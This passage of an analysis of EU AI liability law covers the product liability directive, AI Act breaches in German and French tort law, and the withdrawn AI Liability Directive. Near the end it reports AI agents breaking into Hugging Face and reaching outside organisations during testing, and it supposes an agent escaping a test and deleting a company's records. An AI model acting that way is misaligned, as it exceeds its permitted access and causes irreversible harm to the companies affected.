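Only natural persons can claim for their own damage, so a company whose bakery is destroyed in the gas explosion needs another legal basis for its claim. An insurer that has paid the injured resident can take over her claim.

The directive also generally does not cover deployers. The network operator is not liable as a manufacturer just because it ignored the instructions or failed to monitor the system, although both breach the AI Act. It would count as a manufacturer if it had developed the system for its own use, or had substantially modified it without the original manufacturer's involvement. An employer who buys a recruitment filter and an operator who buys a gas control system have normally done neither.

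### Breach of the AI Act in national fault law

People outside the directive's scope can still bring fault-based claims, because Article 2(4) preserves them. The AI Act itself contains no damages claim, although the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does, as Sierek points out in *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis*. He argues that EU law obliges member states to allow damages for many AI Act breaches, because the Act would otherwise not be effective enough. Authorities have trouble discovering some breaches, and many of the Act's rules govern how private parties must treat each other. His examples include the Act's prohibitions, most of the core requirements for high-risk systems, and the deployer's duties to follow instructions and monitor.

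In Germany, the obvious route is section 823(2) of the Civil Code, under which anyone who breaks a law intended to protect another person must compensate that person. The claimant has to prove the breach, and courts will then usually infer fault unless the defendant gives them reason not to. A claimant with a physical injury does not need section 823(2), because section 823(1) already covers such injuries. The resident in the gas example might not even have to prove fault, since German law generally makes the owner of a gas pipeline strictly liable for injuries caused by its gas. Section 823(2) matters much more to people who have lost only money, because section 823(1) does not protect them.

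Under the test of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a rule qualifies as a protective law only if one of its aims is to protect individuals against harm to a specific interest and a damages claim fits into the general system of liability. Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* applies this test and concludes that two duties on providers of general-purpose AI models meet it. Providers must have a policy for respecting copyright holders who opt out of AI training, and must publish a summary of their training content. Its reasons are that copyright belongs to individuals and that no authority could check every opt-out.

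Decisions of the EU's Court of Justice partly support this. In 2002 the Court required a private remedy for breaches of EU rules on labelling fruit, and more recently it required compensation for buyers of cars with unlawful emissions devices. But in other cases, Sierek notes, it found that EU rules protected individuals but left it to national law whether those individuals could claim damages.

Unlike most German writers, Sierek does not regard Article 13 of the AI Act as a protective law. The article requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. Sierek accepts that it also benefits third parties and that product safety rules generally count as protective laws, but he fears that providers would owe compensation to an unmanageable number of people for financial losses the providers could not foresee. He considers it enough that the deployer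 can sue the provider under their contract.

Sierek's concern about open-ended liability is reasonable, and his solution works when the deployer has lost money. But it relies on enforcement by the deployer, who has the least reason to complain. An employer whose hiring filter rejects women may never notice a loss and may not want to sue the company that supplied it. Although Sierek takes this position on Article 13, he expects many other duties in the EU's digital laws to support claims in tort or competition law.

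Ruttloff and colleagues consider it unsettled whether the AI literacy duty is a protective law and whether it protects people outside the company. They cite two commentaries for the view that it is a protective law. Until courts rule on particular articles, a German claimant cannot be sure which breaches of the Act can support a claim based on a protective law.

In France, Article 1240 of the Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, and courts generally treat the breach of a legal duty as a fault. They do not ask whether the duty was created to protect the claimant, and they compensate for purely financial loss. The rejected applicant would therefore have an easier claim in France than in Germany, but in both countries she would still have to prove that the biased data led to her rejection. The withdrawn proposal would have let the court presume that link.

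### Few duties to breach before December 2027

Most of these questions will remain theoretical for the next year. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, by 16 months to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the duties now start in August 2028. The gas system falls under the December 2027 date. If it caused the kitchen explosion in February 2027, the resident could not rely on a breach of the accuracy requirement, because that requirement would not yet apply.

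The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when its requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A gas control system sold in 2027 could therefore run for years without having to meet those requirements. The new product liability rules would still apply to it, including those on disclosure and the presumptions for obvious malfunctions and excessive difficulty of proof. Other safety laws can partly make up for the missing duties. Recital 166 of the AI Act refers to the General Product Safety Regulation for AI in products that are not high-risk, but that regulation covers consumer products, so it is more likely to help someone injured by a household robot than by a gas control system.

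A few AI Act duties already apply. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and the Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025. One prohibits manipulative systems that cause significant harm. If a chatbot manipulated a user into injuring himself, his injury would be the kind of harm that prohibition is meant to prevent. It is less clear that a court would treat an outright ban as a product safety requirement.

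The 2026 amendment also changes which law a claimant will rely on. Under a new Article 2(13), a product's own safety law may replace certain AI Act duties where it protects people at least as well. Chambers describes a similar change for machinery, with the EU's Machinery Regulation becoming the main rules for built-in AI. An injured worker should lose little, because a breach of the Machinery Regulation can also lead a court to presume a defect.

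Delays in national law may cause more trouble. The directive takes effect through national legislation, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky 2026) reports that Austria's consultation on its bill ended on 12 November and that the government had still not submitted the bill to parliament on 4 December. If Austria misses the deadline, a claimant there could not rely directly on Article 10 against a manufacturer, because directives do not directly bind private companies. She would have to persuade the court to interpret existing Austrian law, as far as its wording allows, in line with the directive, or sue the Austrian state for failing to adopt the new rules on time.

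## Why was the proposal withdrawn, and who wants it back?

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the text. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, both had to approve the law, but neither had settled its position after more than two years with the draft. Many governments and MEPs doubted that the EU needed the law, and the Commission had little hard evidence to persuade them.

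### How the Commission estimated the benefits

In its 2022 impact assessment, the European Commission compared three options. The first would ease the burden of proof through disclosure and presumptions. The second would also introduce strict liability for certain risky uses of AI, possibly with compulsory insurance. The Commission proposed the third, which would ease the burden of proof immediately and reconsider strict liability later.

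The Commission's public consultation drew 233 responses to its questions about AI. It did not ask about this staged approach separately, but it did ask whether courts should presume causation when a provider had breached the AI Act. Among 86 businesses and business associations, 36 opposed this presumption and 26 supported it. More of them, 54, opposed letting courts draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose information.

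The Commission estimated that its proposal would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. This was 5% of the part of the 2025 market that it expected unclear and differing liability rules to harm. That part must therefore have been worth about €10 billion in the low scenario and €22 billion in the high one.

The 5% is hard to defend. It came from a study by the consultancy Deloitte, which predicted about 5% more cross-border trade in six kinds of AI products and services if the EU both eased the burden of proof and harmonised strict liability. The Commission applied this percentage to the whole affected market, even though its proposal left out strict liability. It argued that the gains would come mainly from legal certainty and consumer trust, which the milder proposal would also provide. On that reasoning, almost any clear and uniform rule would have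 produced a similar figure, so the estimate is weak evidence for the effect of this presumption.

The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, noticed that the Deloitte study did not model the options in the report. It also asked for a better explanation of why the benefits to businesses would exceed their costs, since businesses seemed to think otherwise. The Commission acknowledged the uncertainty in its revised report but still considered the study relevant.

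The Commission's estimate for individual lawsuits was no firmer. Experts had suggested that victims would spend €4,149 more on technical advice in AI cases than in others. The Commission assumed that its proposal would halve this extra cost, saving each victim about €2,000, and that defendants would spend between €200 and €1,600 more. The estimate left out people who would not have sued without the proposal, although these were the victims consumer groups worried about most.

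In September 2024, Parliament's research service published a second assessment by Hacker, who had called the original proposal half-hearted. He criticised the Commission for considering too few options and for cutting short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability. According to Parliament's summary, he recommended covering general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and ordinary software, and discussed a mix of fault-based and strict liability. He also recommended replacing the directive with a software liability regulation, which would apply directly in every member state.

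Governments disagreed about this too. Latvia cited the study and wanted to consider strict liability, particularly for banned AI systems. Denmark cited the idea of covering all software as a reason not to go beyond a rebuttable presumption.

### What the governments objected to

Most governments had taken no firm position when the Commission prepared the proposal. France said that by 17 May 2024 a majority had major reservations about continuing the negotiations. In October the Council of the EU circulated written comments from 14 governments, mainly on disclosure in Article 3 and the presumption of causation in Article 4.

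France did not want the negotiations to resume. It argued that French judges could already presume a causal link and order parties to produce evidence. Sweden asked to remove the presumptions because they conflicted with its principle that courts evaluate evidence freely. The Czech Republic found it hard to judge whether the rules were necessary when nobody had experience of such cases.

But few governments rejected the presumption outright. Croatia supported it, and Austria called a rebuttable presumption "fine". Italy could accept one if it did not amount to strict liability, and Lithuania wanted fewer conditions. The most common complaint was that Article 4 was too complicated. Finland found it "very difficult to understand", and Austria doubted that its small benefit to victims would matter much in practice.

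The Netherlands supported the idea of a presumption but feared that this version would make claims harder for Dutch victims. It gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby's chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or the steering may have failed after the software recognised it. The claimant would have had to prove which of these happened before the court presumed anything. The Dutch government proposed a presumption that covered the whole link from the defendant's fault to the damage. This would have been simpler and more useful to victims, but harsher on companies.

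The Netherlands also wanted to delete the exceptions for cases where the claimant had enough evidence or the system was not high-risk, because it expected defendants to use them to prolong lawsuits. Austria asked whether a company that obeyed a disclosure order would escape the presumption. If so, a claimant could not have had both the documents and the presumption.

Belgium doubted that the presumption would help when a deployer had failed to monitor a system. Monitoring normally begins after the system has produced an output, so the deployer could easily show that better monitoring would not have prevented that output. This objection is good for a single accident but weaker for a recruitment filter that rejects women for months, because an employer who had noticed the first rejections could have prevented the later ones.

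Article 3 drew different objections, because it interfered with national court procedure. Finland strongly opposed any disclosure before a lawsuit, and Belgium pointed out that its law did not recognise a "potential claimant". Sweden and France thought their own disclosure rules were sufficient. The Netherlands wanted judges to decide for themselves what to conclude from a refusal to disclose, whereas the draft required them to presume a breach. Poland worried instead that victims might find it too difficult to seek evidence from the defendant before turning to a third party.

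A shorter text would have met many of these objections, but governments would still have had to decide whom it should favour. For example, Denmark wanted to limit the directive to high-risk systems, while Belgium did not want liability to depend on the AI Act's categories.

### Parliament never voted on the draft

Axel Voss, a German MEP from the centre-right European People's Party, was responsible for the draft in Parliament's legal affairs committee. He wanted to harmonise the 27 national liability systems and did not think this would create an administrative problem for companies, Agence Europe reported in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. In the same debate, Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive, but a liberal MEP called it "profoundly unnecessary" and said that existing law covered every known case.

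In May 2025 the internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose its rejection. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative, was responsible for the internal market committee's opinion. Earlier that year, however, that committee's coordinators had wanted to keep the directive on the agenda, according to Digital Watch's *EU delays AI liability directive due to stalled negotiations*.

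The European Parliament's record contains no vote adopting the directive, although some law firms have written that Parliament adopted it. In 2020, two years before the Commission published its draft, Parliament adopted a resolution by Voss that asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, but the resolution did not make law. Voss planned to present his report on the Commission's draft in June 2025, and Parliament was to vote in February 2026. The Commission announced the withdrawal before he could finish the report.

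### From the announcement to the formal withdrawal

Voss had just begun consulting industry on the draft. He told Euronews (2025) that the decision would bring a "Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech". The Commission had said in its work programme that it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

In April, civil society groups wrote to the Commission asking for new liability rules. Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped lead the negotiations on the AI Act, sent a separate letter. The two MEPs asked the Commission to include an updated directive in the package of simpler digital rules it planned for the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*.

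Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told MEPs that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing new rules. She also said she preferred regulations to directives, which member states implement in different ways (Euronews, 2025). Setting liability rules through a regulation would avoid her second objection. The Brussels think tank CEPS had already proposed this in *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), and Hacker's study had recommended it too.

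The Commission published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025. Parliament could still have challenged it before the EU's Court of Justice. *EU parliamentary committee to vote on AI liability withdrawal challenge next week* (Bertuzzi, 2025) compares such a challenge to legal action over a bill on patents. Parliament's legal affairs committee decided against going to court on 3 December (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

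### Why did the Commission give up?

The governments' resistance is the best-documented explanation for the withdrawal. The Commission was right that agreement looked distant, but it had not tried every way of reaching one. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing, and Parliament had not yet adopted a negotiating position. The Commission gave up before Parliament and the Council had begun negotiating because it expected the negotiations to fail.

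The Commission also wanted fewer rules. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* describes a work programme designed to reduce administrative burdens. At the AI Action Summit in Paris that same week, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to "make it easier" for the AI market to grow. The official reason for the withdrawal was deadlock, which the Commission could have tried to resolve with a simpler draft. But because it wanted to cut legislation, it had little reason to write one.

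Industry associations had called the directive unnecessary, and their lobbying may have contributed. But several governments had raised similar objections, so the withdrawal does not show how much the lobbying achieved.

The most contentious explanation is pressure from the United States. Vice President JD Vance criticised excessive regulation of AI in a speech at the Paris summit on 11 February, the day the Commission announced the withdrawal. In an interview with the Financial Times that week, Virkkunen denied that the Commission had acted under American pressure. She said the Commission wanted to make Europe more competitive by cutting bureaucracy, according to Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*.

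Vance's speech can hardly have caused a decision announced the same day. The Commission could still have considered the new administration's views, and a denial from the person defending the decision does not rule this out. But the directive was in trouble before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. In *EU AI Liability Directive on hold*, the law firm Linklaters described doubts in both Parliament and the Council less than two years after the Commission published the proposal.

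The governments' reluctance probably made the directive easy to drop. The Commission did not wait for Voss's report because it wanted to cut rules. American pressure may have influenced the timing, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### The dispute returns

Parliament's legal affairs committee had also commissioned Bertolini's study, published in July 2025. He concluded that neither the Revised Product Liability Directive nor the withdrawn proposal dealt adequately with high-risk AI, and called for a separate strict liability regime (Inside Privacy, *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*). The AI Act would then matter mainly because its categories would determine which systems were subject to strict liability.

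The issue became more urgent in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By October the Commission was looking into reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had gained access to outside organisations during testing. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Uuk said that several MEPs, including Voss, Benifei and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, saw gaps in how the law covers harm to people or businesses from companies' experiments. Virkkunen maintained at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

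When Parliament debated global rules for AI on 22 October 2026, MEPs returned to the withdrawn directive. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported it but had met "a big reluctance by the Council". He also said that the AI Act and the Revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability, as Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Benifei had told the same outlet that fines under the AI Act do not compensate victims, and that fault and causation remain difficult to prove when AI systems act autonomously.

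Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, came closest to asking for the old presumption. He called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Van Sparrentak wanted a stronger liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, where everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. The Revised Product Liability Directive already makes manufacturers pay when software injures people, but not when a cyberattack hits a company. Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

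Voss now wanted liability requirements as part of an international inspection system modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before AI systems reach the market. This too would go well beyond the 2022 draft. His party colleague Arba Kokalari, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, opposed more regulation. She accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind, and said the AI Act already provided a full set of rules, although some do not yet apply.

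Reviving the 2022 draft unchanged would do little about the incidents that restarted the debate, though it would be much more useful to the rejected job applicant. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and deletes a company's customer records. The company could claim under the draft, but a general-purpose agent is not automatically a high-risk system. If this one were not high-risk, the company would have to prove, without a right to disclosure, that the developer had breached a duty during the test. France pointed out in 2024 that the draft did not specifically cover providers of the most powerful general-purpose models.
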